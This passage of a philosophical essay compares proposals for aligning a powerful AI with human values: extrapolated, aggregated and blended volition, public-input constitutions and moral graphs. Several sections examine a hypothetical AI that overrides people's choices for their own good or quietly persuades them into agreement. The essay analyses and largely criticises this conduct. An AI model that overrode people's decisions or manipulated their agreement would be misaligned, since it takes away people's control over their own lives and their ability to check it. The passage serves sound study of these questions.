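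The two constitutions overlapped by roughly half. The public's constitution emphasized impartiality and the needs of people with disabilities more than Anthropic's did. A model trained on it showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test than one trained on Anthropic's, and did about equally well in language and mathematics. This is a good practical result, although *C3AI* (2025) notes that nobody had yet investigated how closely such a model follows any particular principle.

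The trial produced a list of widely shared views. People voted on each statement separately, and the researchers then merged and reworded the winning statements. Huang and colleagues didn't try to resolve conflicts between the principles and left the model to weigh them. CBV would require people to resolve those conflicts themselves and then accept the result as a whole. The researchers also screened out anyone who wasn't familiar with generative AI, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. The filter was reasonable for an experiment, but a powerful AI would also affect people who have never heard of a chatbot.

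OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a similar exercise. The company surveyed more than 1,000 people from around the world about how its models should behave and compared their views with its Model Spec, the document that sets out the intended behavior. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a news summary, reports participants from more than 50 countries of origin and 80% agreement with the document. OpenAI changed parts of the Model Spec in response to the disagreements.

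OpenAI consulted participants about an existing text. They could show the company where they disagreed, but it decided what to change and didn't need their agreement to adopt the result. The comparison with the Model Spec was closer to a survey of common views and didn't produce a blend. The exercise was still useful, because people often find it easier to object to a concrete proposal than to write one.

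### Asking which value is wiser

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, complain that voting on statements treats very different things as values. They quote "The AI should be fun" and "The AI should not give advice", both statements that came out of the Anthropic trial. They instead interviewed 500 people chosen to represent Americans by age, sex and political affiliation.

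A chatbot asked participants what an AI should consider when it answers a difficult question, such as one from a Christian girl considering an abortion. If a participant replied with a slogan such as "Abortion is murder", the chatbot asked about choices they had made and what they had paid attention to. It then wrote the answer on a "values card" for the participant to correct. One person might want the AI to help the girl make her own choice without imposing an agenda, and another might want it to help her find people with more life experience. An AI could do both, although these two people may vote for opposite laws.

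The researchers then asked participants which values were wiser. GPT-4 wrote stories about people who moved from one value to another, and participants judged whether those people had become wiser. If a majority said yes, the researchers drew a link from the old value to the new one. The resulting "moral graph" had 85 values and 100 links. To find the best values, the researchers used PageRank, which Google developed to rank web pages. A value ranks high if people judge it wiser than other high-ranking values, so it can rank first without being the most common.

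This involves the kind of extrapolation that Goertzel and Pitt expected in CBV. Participants themselves judge what someone would value after growing wiser, which is part of what Yudkowsky wanted an AI to predict. But they had a good deal of help from GPT-4. Klingefjord and colleagues had it write the stories so that each change would seem like a gain in wisdom, and they acknowledge that the method is open to bias from the model. A good check would be to write equally persuasive stories in the opposite direction and see whether people still preferred the same values.

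Some of the winning values may be blends, because the researchers counted a value as wiser if it balanced an earlier one with other important concerns. The links in the graph are majority judgments. Participants didn't have to approve the whole graph, but 89% thought it was fair, even if their own value wasn't voted the wisest. Separately, 89.1% felt that the process had represented them well, which leaves about 55 people who didn't say so. The graph would have passed if 85% of participants had needed to feel well represented, but not if all of them had.

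The median participant finished in 15 minutes, which is quick for a conversation about abortion. This suggests that people can find common ground on how a chatbot should talk about a moral question much faster than they could settle the question itself.

### Whether agreement lasts and who stays away

These trials don't show whether agreement lasts. Tessler and colleagues measured people's positions immediately after the sessions, and the other trials' results also describe what people thought at the time. The best evidence comes from a study of persuasion, Walter's *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (2025), in which chatbots talked with Americans about divisive issues. In one experiment, this reduced polarization by 20 percentage points, and the effect persisted for a month. This shows that a conversation with a chatbot that is trying to persuade people can have lasting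 effects, but not that an agreement people work out among themselves will last.

*Beyond argumentation*, a working paper on two experiments with 5,000 participants, tested something closer to Goertzel and Pitt's moderator. An AI asked people to explain their arguments for their own position. On one proposal about guns and mental health, this moderated extreme positions more than private reflective writing did. Explaining their views may therefore make people's views easier to blend, even before they hear anyone else's.

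A blend could lose support even if nobody reconsiders it. In Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's study of moral dilemmas, 14% of answers switched sides within about a week. Suppose 95% of people accept a blend, and 14% of those on each side then change their answers at random. Acceptance falls to 0.95 × 0.86 + 0.05 × 0.14, or about 82%, so a blend that passed a 90% threshold would fail it a week later. People may change their answers less often about a text they helped write than about an invented dilemma. But organizers should ask at least twice, some weeks apart, before they treat anyone's acceptance as settled.

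They also have to get people to take part. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, surveyed 1,850 Germans and found an "AI penalty", meaning that people were less willing to join a discussion if AI would help to run it. If those who distrust AI stay away, the blend will reflect only the views of people who trust it, and supporters of a powerful AI should not be the only ones who decide its goals.

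Others will stay away because they are busy. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* describes how Americans revised the rules for allocating donated kidneys. Patients, doctors and other experts gave several rounds of feedback, and the new rules won wide praise, but the process took 20 years. Humanity may not have that long to agree on goals for a powerful AI. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that AI mediators haven't removed the main bottleneck, because people still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. It proposes that AI representatives, which are much like Goertzel and Pitt's personal profiles, deliberate on people's behalf.

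Representatives could explore far more futures than their owners have time for, and could discard blends that their owners would plainly hate. If Maria's representative accepted a blend for her, though, that would only be a prediction that she would agree, and CBV was meant to replace such predictions with people's own answers. Her representative could do most of the reading and arguing, then bring her a short list of the points where the blend departs from what she called essential. She would still have to read that list and accept the blend herself.

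## Checking whether the result overrides people for their own good

An AI is paternalistic when it interferes with someone's choice, against their present judgment, for their own good. Goertzel fears that CEV would do this to everybody. But an AI might go against people's choices for several reasons, and not all of them call for the same response.

| Why the AI overrides the choice | Example | Is it paternalism? |
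|---|---|---|
| The person has a fact wrong | A man is about to drink antifreeze, thinking it is a sports drink | Yes |
| The person disowns the desire | A smoker who wants to quit reaches for a cigarette | Yes |
| Other people want something else | A man wants a loud party and his neighbors want to sleep | No, because the AI is acting for the neighbors |

### Correcting a mistaken belief

The antifreeze example comes from Conly's *Against Autonomy*, which defends laws that force people to do what is good for them. Hardly anyone would object to grabbing the bottle, because the man would be grateful as soon as he read the label.

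A doctor who gives a Jehovah's Witness a blood transfusion because she thinks his religion is false also overrides a choice she thinks rests on a mistake. But the patient has heard her argument and rejected it, and he may regard the transfusion as an assault even if it saves his life. Goertzel's reluctance to let facts always override preferences makes sense here. CAV doesn't fully protect the patient, though, because his belief could be dropped from the shared set for lack of evidence without anyone talking to him.

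*Why idealize?* (Enoch 2005) uses the watch to illustrate a challenge to any theory that bases people's good on their desires but corrects those desires first. Sobel summarizes the challenge as a dilemma. A theory based on actual desires has an obvious rationale but gives absurd answers, such as that the antifreeze is good for the man. A theory based on improved desires gives better answers, but its defenders have to explain why the improvement matters without appealing to some other standard of what is good. They can't justify the theory just by showing that it gives the right answers, because many different theories could be built to do that.

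Enoch allows one exception, for theorists who admit that they are revising our ordinary idea of value instead of describing it. Yudkowsky could probably claim this exception, because in 2004 he proposed to take the reply he would give if he were better informed and more the person he wished he were, and "call it the right answer".

Sobel thinks other theorists have an answer too. Someone testing which ice cream you like best might have you cleanse your palate between flavors and vary the order of tasting. These steps improve the test, even though nobody knows beforehand which flavor should win. Better information about an option improves your desire in the same way. Sobel adds that anyone who wanted to rig the result would be unlikely to consult a fully informed self, since nobody knows much about what such a person would want. This is a good defense against the charge of rigging, but it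 also supports Goertzel's complaint about speculation. Enoch, in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, wasn't persuaded. Dorsey agrees with Sobel that such theories must improve people's desires, but thinks most of them go about it the wrong way.

Never correcting anybody also has a drawback. The blog post *Why We Need to Idealize Ethics* (2006) argues against the view that disapproving of something is enough to make it wrong for you. If that were true, nobody's moral views could be mistaken, and reflecting on them would be pointless. Goertzel doesn't hold this view. He expects people to be wrong about a great deal and wants them to discover their mistakes for themselves.

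Sobel's argument justifies an AI in correcting people's false beliefs about what an option would be like, but not without their knowledge. The AI should tell them the facts and let them choose again. It should act first only when there is no time to talk and they would readily agree afterward. It could therefore act first in the case of the man with the antifreeze, but not in that of the Jehovah's Witness.

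### Murder and marriage

This check is harder to apply to desires that people disown. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred wants to murder Steve, but Yudkowsky leaves the murder out of Fred's volition because Fred's real motive is a hatred that Fred himself condemns.

In *Coherent Aggregated Volition*, Goertzel rewrites the story, keeping most of its wording, so that Fred decides to marry Susie. Fred says he wants to because she is smart and sexy. The AI finds that he believes sex appeal is never a good reason to marry, and that he hopes to become a being of pure energy who feels no lust. It also finds that he really wants Susie because she reminds him of his mother. Without that attraction he would reject the marriage and be disgusted with his earlier self, so by the same reasoning the marriage isn't part of his volition. Goertzel says he would be "extremely wary" of any being that imposed such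 a conclusion on him and told him it was what he really wanted. In Goertzel's sense of the word, Fred's volition is to kill Steve in the original story and to marry Susie in the rewritten one.

The AI compares Fred's stated motive with his real one, finds that Fred condemns the real one, and predicts regret. This reasoning works equally well for a wedding, so it doesn't depend on the harm to Steve. Readers who accept the verdict on the murder because Steve would die haven't accepted the method. As Cholbi (2016) explains, John Stuart Mill allowed interference that prevents someone from harming others, but not interference for the person's own good. On that view, a police officer can stop Fred to protect Steve, without any theory about Fred's better self.

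But the AI may be right that Fred shouldn't marry Susie, and a good friend might tell him the same. The marriage also affects Susie, who could spend years with a husband who is disgusted by his choice. Unlike Steve, though, she can refuse.

Goertzel also changes the question. Yudkowsky wrote that he wouldn't murder Steve whatever Fred's volition was, and that he raised the case only to ask whether the murder would count as *helping* Fred. An AI that concludes the wedding isn't part of Fred's volition might decline to arrange it, whereas Goertzel imagines one that reshapes Fred's world to prevent it. If the AI only declines, Fred may be able to get help elsewhere, but if it also runs the registry office, declining may be enough to prevent the wedding.

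The essay *Against Paternalism* says that you don't respect a smoker who wants to quit if you throw away his cigarettes over his protests. It would be different if he had asked you last week to do that, because then he would have chosen the interference himself. Fred, however, has never asked anyone to protect him from his attraction to Susie.

Sobel's defense of better information doesn't help the AI much here. He describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible. Fred, however, may already know what life with Susie would be like, and his trouble is that he would rather not want it. Sobel mentions Michael Smith's argument that theories based on desire give no reason to favor a desire *about* one's desires over whichever desire is stronger. If Smith is right, Fred's hope to be free of lust is just one more desire, to be weighed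 by its strength.

But Fred doesn't know why he wants Susie, and the AI could tell him. He might be appalled and call off the wedding, or he might laugh and say that plenty of men marry women who remind them of their mothers. Telling him treats the problem as a mistaken belief and leaves the decision with him.

### Berlin on the "real" self

The philosopher Isaiah Berlin described the danger in a lecture he gave in 1958. Berlin (1969), in *Two Concepts of Liberty*, begins with the harmless wish to be one's own master. People sometimes feel like slaves to their passions, so they divide themselves into a higher, rational self and a lower one that needs discipline. Someone else may then claim to speak for the higher self, and the argument can proceed in steps:

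1. I know what is good for you better than you do.
2. If you were as wise as I am, you wouldn't resist me.
3. So your real self has already chosen it, and I'm not coercing you.

Berlin accepts that it is sometimes justifiable to coerce people for a goal, such as public health, that they would pursue if they were more enlightened. He objects to treating what people would choose if they were different as what they actually choose, which he calls a "monstrous impersonation". This allows a ruler to ignore everything they say.

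CEV needs only the second step, but its vocabulary makes the third easy to take. Calling the prediction Fred's "volition" suggests that he has already willed it, and Goertzel objects that this use has little to do with the word's ordinary meaning. Yudkowsky disclaims the authority that Berlin feared, saying that a CEV "has no moral authority" and that he would have no obligation to change his opinions to match it. Renaming the prediction would remove the impersonation, but somebody would still have to justify acting on it against Fred's will.

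Berlin also warns that the "real" self can grow into a tribe, a church, a state or a society that includes the dead and the unborn, which imposes its will on its members for the sake of their higher freedom. CEV's picture of humanity grown up together is uncomfortably close to this. A tyrant can simply announce what the nation wants, while CEV's predictions would at least start from the minds of living people, although Fred couldn't check those predictions.

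### Growing past one's own illusions

Goertzel also feels uneasy about an AI resolving people's illusions and inconsistencies for them, because outgrowing these is part of being human. If Fred doesn't love Susie in the right way, finding this out is part of his life, and an AI that decides it for him takes away some of his humanity. Goertzel wonders whether a mind with all its irrationality resolved would still be human.

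Yudkowsky shares some of this feeling. He values self-reliance, and when Fred asks for the wrong box, one option he lists is to let Fred make the mistake and learn from it. He wants CEV to give humanity "emergency first aid" without doing humanity's work for it, and he looks forward to a time when people are wise enough for their direct votes to take over.

He also thinks that a CEV shouldn't argue with people or even display its reasoning, because people should invent their own philosophies instead of asking their extrapolated selves for answers. So his AI wouldn't tell Fred what Fred really wants. But silence would be worse in one way, because Fred's plans might fail without his learning why. He would have nothing to argue against, and he couldn't grow past an illusion that nobody had told him about.

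Whether interference stops people from growing is partly a question of fact. Mill thought that people need freedom to develop independent characters. Berlin cites Mill's critic James Stephen, who replied that love of truth and fiery individualism grow at least as often under strict discipline, for example among the Calvinists of Scotland. So Fred might mature even under an AI that interferes. The objection is also much stronger for the wedding than for the murder, because Steve shouldn't have to die for Fred to learn about hatred.

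### Friends, genies and background rules

Yudkowsky himself warned against paternalism in 2004. He wrote that a friend shouldn't extrapolate your wishes beyond the point where you would readily agree, because people are too bad at such predictions and evolution has made them too fond of running other people's lives "for their own good". In his example, if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". Yudkowsky makes exceptions for cases such as parents and children.

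Yudkowsky thinks a superintelligence needs different precautions. Suppose you give Fred a genie that explains why his wish is dangerous but grants it when he insists, and the wish kills him. Yudkowsky sees little moral difference between killing Fred this way and shooting him.

This is a good reason for a genie to refuse some wishes, but a much weaker reason to grant wishes that Fred never made. A superintelligence might predict people better than a friend can and feel no urge to meddle, but the people who design its predictions do. Fred can also stop seeing a meddling friend, but he may not be able to avoid a superintelligence.

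CEV requires less agreement to prevent something than to make it happen, but this rule gives Fred little protection because stopping a wedding counts as preventing something. Yudkowsky wants our distant future selves to have a strong ability to tell us that we will regret what we are about to do, and Fred's future self regrets Susie.

The best protection against paternalism in Yudkowsky's 2004 paper, "Coherent Extrapolated Volition", is its preference for a few universal background rules over managing "every detail of individual lives". These rules would be something like laws of nature. One current rule, which Yudkowsky would like to change, is that people grow old, weaken and die. He also thinks people should be able to learn all the rules in a reasonable time and understand how they work. An AI that abolished aging and otherwise left people alone would not have to judge what is best for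 any particular person.

But Yudkowsky doesn't build this preference into CEV. He expects extrapolated humanity to choose it, and he takes the same approach to rights. When a reader, Christian Rovner, worried that CEV could coerce individuals, Yudkowsky replied that programmers who wrote in a list of rights would be taking over the world, and that if he wrote down ten rights, he would get at least three wrong. He guessed that humanity would adopt a bill of rights soon afterward. His modesty is attractive, but it makes Fred's freedom to marry depend on a prediction about what everyone would want.

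An AI shouldn't override a disowned desire that mainly affects the person who has it, unless that person has asked it to. It can tell Fred what it has found and offer to help him change. CEV might behave this way, but its definition doesn't require it to.

### Bob Jones and the Martians

CAV avoids judging people by their better selves. In Goertzel and Pitt's example, Bob Jones longs to kill Martians but also aspires to nonviolence. CAV drops the longing because it is a rare wish that fits badly with the rest, and it gives his aspiration no special power to cancel the longing.

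This protects the Martians only while few people share Bob's longing. Suppose that 45 people in a population of 100 are like Bob, 30 want to kill Martians and have no wish to be nonviolent, and 25 have neither attitude. Counting differences on the two goals gives these averages:

| Shared set | Average distance from people's own sets |
|---|---|
| Kill Martians, no commitment to nonviolence | 0.70 |
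| Kill Martians and be nonviolent (inconsistent) | 0.80 |
| Neither | 1.20 |
| Be nonviolent and spare the Martians | 1.30 |

By the criteria of closeness and consistency, CAV selects killing the Martians. But 45 of the 75 people who long to kill them wish they didn't feel that way. If CEV moved those 45 to the other side, only 30 people would still want to kill the Martians.

Goertzel's method of changing the example can also be used against CAV. Suppose that Bob wants to live alone in a cave on Mars. This desire is as rare as wanting to kill Martians, and it may fit just as badly with what most people value. CAV would exclude it for the same reasons, although it harms nobody. The AI might still leave Bob in peace if the shared set of values included a general goal of letting people live as they like. But if most people thought that everyone should live in a community, the AI might bring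 him home. In earlier work, Goertzel had defined a friendly AI partly by its respect for "the autonomy of human choice". CAV doesn't itself require this respect, so the AI would have it only if it were among people's present values.

Enoch's *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy* distinguishes two things that people value in autonomy, and both bear on whether it is better to lose out because your values are unusual than to be overruled by a better version of yourself. Nonalienation is, roughly, living in accordance with what you care about most deeply. Sovereignty is having the final say over your own life.

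| Proposal | Does Bob have the final say? | Does the result fit what he cares about most? |
|---|---|---|
| CEV | No | Yes, if the prediction about him is right and enough other people agree |
| CAV | No, his record is one among billions | Only where enough other people share it |
| CBV | Only if he can really refuse | Yes, if the blend keeps what is essential to him |

An outlier has some advantages. Nobody tells Bob that he secretly agrees with the result, so Berlin's complaint about impersonation doesn't apply. He can also try to win other people over before the next calculation, whereas he can't refute a prediction about himself, because his protests may only show that he hasn't matured yet. On the other hand, CEV could give Bob a reason for stopping him that he already accepts, while the fact that hardly anyone agrees with him isn't a reason to think he was wrong. If he sincerely aspires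 to nonviolence, he may be glad that somebody stopped him.

How much that matters depends on the kind of disagreement. Manne and Sobel (2014) observe that if you know the way to grandmother's house and I don't, we shouldn't flip a coin over which road to take. When we only have different preferences, some impartial solution is usually appropriate. A person who disagrees with everyone else about the facts may be the only one who is right, and CAV's evidence criterion gives that person some protection. Someone with unusual tastes has less reason to complain if the procedure is fair.

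CEV can also overrule people whose improved wishes are outliers. After improving everyone's wishes, it still has to combine them, so Bob's improved wishes could override what he wants now, and everyone else's could then override his improved wishes. Yudkowsky acknowledged that he might be among the 5% of people whose philosophies work out to pure libertarianism, and that the majority might then coerce him.

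Overriding people because others want something else is often justified. In a 1962 television interview, Berlin gave two adequate reasons for controlling people: they need other goods besides freedom, such as security, and one person's freedom can destroy another's. He added that "curtailing freedom isn't the same as freedom" (his reply is reprinted on the *Two Concepts of Liberty* page of his official website). By that standard, an AI may stop Bob from killing Martians and should admit that it is restricting him, but it needs a much better reason than his unpopularity to bring him home from his cave.

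### Dissenters in a discussion

CBV should be the least paternalistic of the three proposals, because people can reject a blend that leaves out too much of their view. But they have to reject it in front of others, after a long process meant to bring them together.

The moderators that Goertzel and Pitt want would have to decide what counts as an insult. A farmer who calls the other side's plan theft may be rude, or he may be stating his main objection. Goertzel and Pitt distrust elites who claim to know what is best for everyone, "even if they are genuine saints", and moderators deserve some of the same distrust. A moderator could keep the farmer's original words on record and ask him to rephrase them.

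Facilitators influence the group more subtly, by choosing which conflicts it should discuss next. A person who won't give way can then become the problem that everyone else is trying to solve. The emotional bonds that Goertzel and Pitt hope for make it harder to hold out, because refusing now means disappointing friends. The anonymous panels they suggest would relieve some of the pressure, as would a private vote held some weeks after the group has gone home. Facilitators should also present agreeing to disagree as a respectable outcome from the start.

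Some people concede before the discussion begins. Enoch argues elsewhere that preferences shaped by injustice are less autonomous. A tenant whose landlords have always ignored him may accept a poor blend because he has learned to expect nothing better. If organizers discount his acceptance, they are overriding him for his own good. They could instead show him what other tenants have obtained and ask him again.

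The most serious worry is that a sufficiently persuasive AGI facilitator could get everybody to accept almost any blend without overriding anyone. Berlin points out that if freedom means being able to do what you wish, a tyrant or "hidden persuader" can make people free by training them to wish for less. People's agreement counts for more if the facilitator has no preferred outcome and if different facilitators, working separately with similar groups, arrive at similar blends.

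## Checking for present errors carried into the result

An AI that takes people largely as they are avoids imposing someone else's idea of their better selves on them, but it also adopts their mistakes. If most people today are wrong about something important, an accurate summary of their values will be wrong about it too, and a powerful AI may then act on the mistake everywhere.

### A machine built by slave owners

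Bostrom and Yudkowsky make this charge in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* with an example close to Arbital's about the ancient Greeks. If Archimedes had built a long-lasting AI with a fixed version of the moral code of his time, when people accepted slavery, we would probably still have slavery now. They expect later civilizations to find similar faults in ours, including some nobody has noticed yet. Perhaps people will come to see compulsory schooling as child abuse, or perhaps letting children leave school at 18.

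Archimedes couldn't have solved the problem by having the machine change its values at random, because most random changes in ethics would be foolish. He also couldn't have programmed in a better moral code, because he didn't have one. Bostrom and Yudkowsky compare him to the programmers of the chess computer Deep Blue. Those programmers didn't need to know the best moves, but they had to be able to describe what the machine should search for, and nobody can yet describe moral improvement that well.

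In 2004, Yudkowsky argued that direct voting is a bad way to guide a superintelligence because people's decisions don't match their volitions, in his sense of the word. The objection also applies to CAV, which is much closer to a vote than CEV is. Goertzel accepts part of the objection. In *Coherent Aggregated Volition*, he admits that CAV will probably inherit more of what is bad in humanity, and says this makes it feel "more human".

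CAV's criteria can even make a prejudice more thorough. Suppose that in a slave-owning society, 70% of people believe that every person should be free and 80% believe that the enslaved are persons. If both are true, slavery should end, but only 25% accept that. Many people must therefore be inconsistent, which Goertzel allows. Counting differences on the three statements gives these results:

| Consistent set | Average distance from people's own sets |
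|---|---|
| Accept both beliefs and end slavery | 1.25 |
| Give up "every person should be free" and keep slavery | 1.15 |
| Give up "the enslaved are persons" and keep slavery | 1.35 |

The closest consistent set keeps slavery and drops the principle that conflicts with it. An abolitionist would point out the same contradiction but hope that people resolved it by rejecting slavery. CAV can produce this result even when it counts the enslaved, since they could be the 25% who want slavery to end. If CAV also counted how much people care, slavery would end if that 25% cared more than 1.4 times as much about the outcome as everyone else, but this wouldn't help victims who can't answer an interviewer's questions.

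### Which errors each method could remove

Some mistakes are much easier to remove than others.

| Error | In CEV | In CAV | In CBV |
|---|---|---|---|
| A false factual belief | People "knew more" | The evidence criterion | A participant who knows the facts |
| A contradiction | People thought longer and better | The consistency criterion | A facilitator who points it out |
| Passing anger | People were more who they wished to be | The variant for reflective frames of mind | A pause before anyone decides |
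| A consistent prejudice that most people share | Growth, if people would outgrow it | Nothing | A participant who doesn't share it |
| Contentment with a bad situation | Knowledge of the alternatives | Nothing | Someone who has had something better |

Even the entries for CAV that look secure have limits. As in the farming example, the evidence criterion removes a popular falsehood only if the programmers give evidence enough weight. Removing the falsehood may also leave in place the goal it was used to justify. A slave owner may say that the people he owns couldn't look after themselves. Even if the evidence shows that they could, he can go on favoring slavery without contradicting himself if he also wants the profits.

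Goertzel's variant, which uses what people value in reflective frames of mind, would remove rage but keep calm contempt. People can still feel contempt when they are rested, and can defend it politely.

Adding up many people's wishes removes some hatred without correcting anyone's views. Yudkowsky points out that the wishes of two peoples who hate each other cancel out, while those of Gandhi and Martin Luther King, who loved everyone, add up. He gives this as a reason to expect agreement in CEV, but it also applies to CAV. Suppose two groups of 45 people each want to seize the other's land, and 10 other people want neither seizure. Each seizure has 45 supporters and 55 opponents, so CAV rejects both.

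But this depends on the two sides being about equal. If 80 people live on one side and 20 on the other, and nine-tenths of the larger side want the land, 72 of the 100 people support seizing it. So cancellation gives the least protection to small minorities, who have historically had the most to fear from shared prejudice.

### What people correct by talking

CBV relies on discussion to expose mistakes, but discussion can also entrench them. In *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007), Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie had 63 people in Colorado discuss global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. The groups from Boulder, a liberal city, became more liberal on all three issues, while those from Colorado Springs, a conservative city, became more conservative. Opinions within the groups also grew more alike, so a facilitator who looked only at agreement within each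 group would have thought the discussions had gone well.

Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021) found the opposite with mixed groups, in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* They brought together more than 500 American voters for a long weekend, with briefing materials and moderators. Republicans and Democrats moved closer together on many policies and disliked each other less afterward. Republican support for making undocumented immigrants go home before applying to come legally fell from 79% to 40%.

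The studies differed in several ways, but the most important difference was probably who took part. People in a mixed group hear arguments and facts that their friends don't mention, and they meet opponents who aren't as bad as they had imagined. Goertzel and Pitt were therefore right to ask for participants with radically different views. Some opinions hardly change even in a mixed group. In the British citizens' assembly that used an AI mediator, people changed their views on prisons and asylum but not on Brexit, perhaps because they had already heard all the arguments about it.

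Discussion works less well against a prejudice that nearly everyone shares. If 90% of a population share it and an organizer picks groups of five at random, 59% of the groups will contain nobody who questions it (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). With groups of 22, the size of the Mont Fleur team, that falls to about 10%. The organizer can also seek out dissenters, but only if they know there is something to dissent from and someone already questions it.

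### Wanting only what seems possible

People can also be mistaken in a way that looks like contentment. In the fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. In *Sour grapes* (2016, first published in 1983), Elster asks why a society should go by people's wants if people fit those wants to what they can get. On a theory that counts only satisfied wants, keeping the grapes from the fox doesn't harm him, since he thinks they are sour. But he thinks so only because he is convinced he can't have them.

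Elster calls these adaptive preferences. According to LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, he describes an unconscious process that relieves the discomfort of wanting something out of reach. His definition doesn't mention whether the fox would be better off with the grapes.

The economist Amartya Sen gives a grimmer example from a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half of the widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, but only 2.5% of the widows did, although widows were among the most deprived people in the region. An interviewer who recorded these answers for CAV would have concluded that the widowers needed doctors much more than the widows did.

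Nussbaum (2001), in *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, argues that anyone who defends universal norms has to distinguish among the things people actually desire. She and Sen judge a society partly by what people are able to do and be, such as whether they can live in good health, and not only by what they say they want. An AI could follow a list of such abilities, but somebody would have to write it, and CAV was supposed to make that unnecessary.

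Being too quick to find adaptation is also a danger. Khader warns in *Adaptive preferences* that treating these preferences as a lack of autonomy encourages outsiders to discount what deprived people say about their own lives. A woman who eats one meal a day may have given up hoping for two, or she may be fasting for her religion. She would have good reason to resent an interviewer who assumed the first explanation without asking her.

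A better test is to make the missing thing available, for example by offering the widows free medical treatment and seeing how many accept it. The offer changes each widow's situation and lets her answer for herself, so nobody has to predict what she would want if she were less deprived. But the test works only for things that somebody can already provide.

Adaptation is a larger problem for CAV than the fable suggests, because a powerful AI would make many more things possible. Many people say that death gives life its meaning. Some of them may go on believing this even if death becomes avoidable, while others may have made peace with something they can't avoid. Nobody can tell the two groups apart by asking them today. The AI should therefore ask people again whenever it has greatly changed what they can have, and shouldn't withhold new options because people were content without them.

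### Leaving out the worst preferences

CAV's programmers could remove some preferences before combining the rest. The utilitarian economist John Harsanyi thought society should maximize the average satisfaction of people's preferences, but he excluded preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment or malice.

Goodin (1995), in *Laundering preferences*, defends a similar step. A theory based only on satisfaction doesn't distinguish a starving person's meal from a sadist's pleasure, so people usually propose rights to protect the victims. Goodin thinks this gives up on preferences too early, and that we should first see whether we can launder the dirty ones. He adds that theorists hesitate to do so because they treat a preference as a bare ranking of outcomes and ignore what underlies it. CAV could do better if its records included people's reasons, since two people may both want a longer prison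 sentence for a thief, one to protect the neighborhood and the other to enjoy the thief's misery.

Someone still has to decide what counts as malice. A mother who wants her son's murderer to suffer may call this justice, and a programmer who removed her wish would be taking sides in an old dispute about punishment. Yudkowsky rejects this kind of editing for CEV, such as extrapolating people's compassion but not their hatred. He argues that a human mind made the judgment that compassion is good and hatred is bad, so he would rather extrapolate that judgment than have programmers apply their own version of it.

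Whether exclusion brings idealization back depends on why something is excluded. Harsanyi would ignore a sadist's wish even if the sadist kept it after years of reflection, so nobody has to predict what the sadist would become. But Harsanyi also wanted to use the preferences people would have if they knew all the relevant facts and reasoned with the greatest possible care. This is idealization, so Goertzel's objections about speculation apply again.

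People could also exclude some of their own preferences by telling an interviewer which wants they would rather the AI ignored. In the earlier example population, 45 people long to kill Martians but aspire to nonviolence, 30 simply want to kill them and 25 have neither attitude. If the 45 can withdraw their longing, the outcome depends on how the program treats a withdrawn answer.

| Treatment of the 45 longings | Kill the Martians | Neither kill nor commit to nonviolence | Be nonviolent |
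|---|---|---|---|
| Count them | 0.70 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| Leave them out | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Replace them with a wish to spare the Martians | 1.15 | 0.75 | 0.85 |

The numbers are average distances, so the lowest in each row wins. Leaving the longings out isn't enough to save the Martians, because 30 of the remaining 55 people still want to kill them. The 45 have to be able to say what they would rather want. If the program records those preferences, the AI leaves the Martians alone, and nobody has to guess what a better version of anyone would want.

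This works only for wants that people already dislike in themselves. For prejudices that they are comfortable with, an interviewer could borrow another idea of Harsanyi's. He separated people's personal preferences from their moral ones, which give everyone's interests equal weight. To find the second kind, a person asks which society they would choose if they had an equal chance of being anyone in it. If U₁ to Uₙ measure how well life goes for each of its n members, a rational person would choose the society with the highest average:

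(U₁ + U₂ + … + Uₙ) / n

Suppose slavery is worth 2 to each of 60 free people and −20 to each of 40 enslaved people. The average is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 20 = −6.8, so even a slave owner who answered honestly would reject it. But an owner who believes that enslaved people hardly mind might put their loss at 1 each. The average would then be 0.8, and he could honestly approve of slavery. The question therefore works best after the evidence criterion has corrected what people believe about one another's lives.

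### Wild animals and errors that reflection may keep

The writer Brian Tomasik doubts that CEV would handle shared prejudice any better, even though it is meant to predict what people would think after outgrowing it. He is a utilitarian who gives far more weight to suffering than to happiness, and he worries especially about wild animals, many of which die young from hunger, disease or predators. Many people want to keep nature free from human interference, and some want to spread life through the universe, which could greatly increase this suffering.

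In *CEV*, a critique of Yudkowsky's proposal, Tomasik grants that learning more might change some of these wishes but thinks others would survive. He compares them with views on abortion, where people on both sides have thought long and hard and still disagree. A commenter replied that people care more about animals than their behavior suggests, since those who buy meat from farms that treat animals badly also pass laws against cruelty. On this view, more thought might strengthen their concern. Tomasik answered that there were hundreds of organizations for preserving the environment and basically none for reducing wild animal suffering.

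The two sides disagree about what people would come to want, and neither can check. Yudkowsky admits the same uncertainty about kindness in general. He considers it a real possibility that only 20% of people would become nice under extrapolation, and that the other 80% would vote to let anyone with enough computing power create conscious beings and torture them, since the voters would lose nothing by it. He won't adjust CEV to rule this out, because programmers who did that would be replacing humanity's judgment with their own.

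Evolution gives another reason to expect some errors to last. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, illustrate the argument with an example. Suppose you believe that baobabs are native to Australia, then discover that somebody gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief might still be true, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. In debunking arguments, natural selection plays the role of the pill. It shaped our values by favoring whatever helped our ancestors reproduce, which may have had nothing to do with whether the values were right. Jaquet makes such an argument against our bias toward our own species.

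If that bias is built into human minds, people who thought faster and grew up further together might just defend it better. CAV could in principle treat a debunking argument as evidence and lower its support for the belief that animals matter less than people. But some philosophers apply the same argument to all moral values, which would leave the AI with nothing to aim for. Dale and Saad think these sweeping versions are the least plausible, but they still want designers to work out how an AI would respond to them. They also warn that, given humanity's moral record, aligning AI with human preferences "could just as easily cause catastrophe as prevent it".

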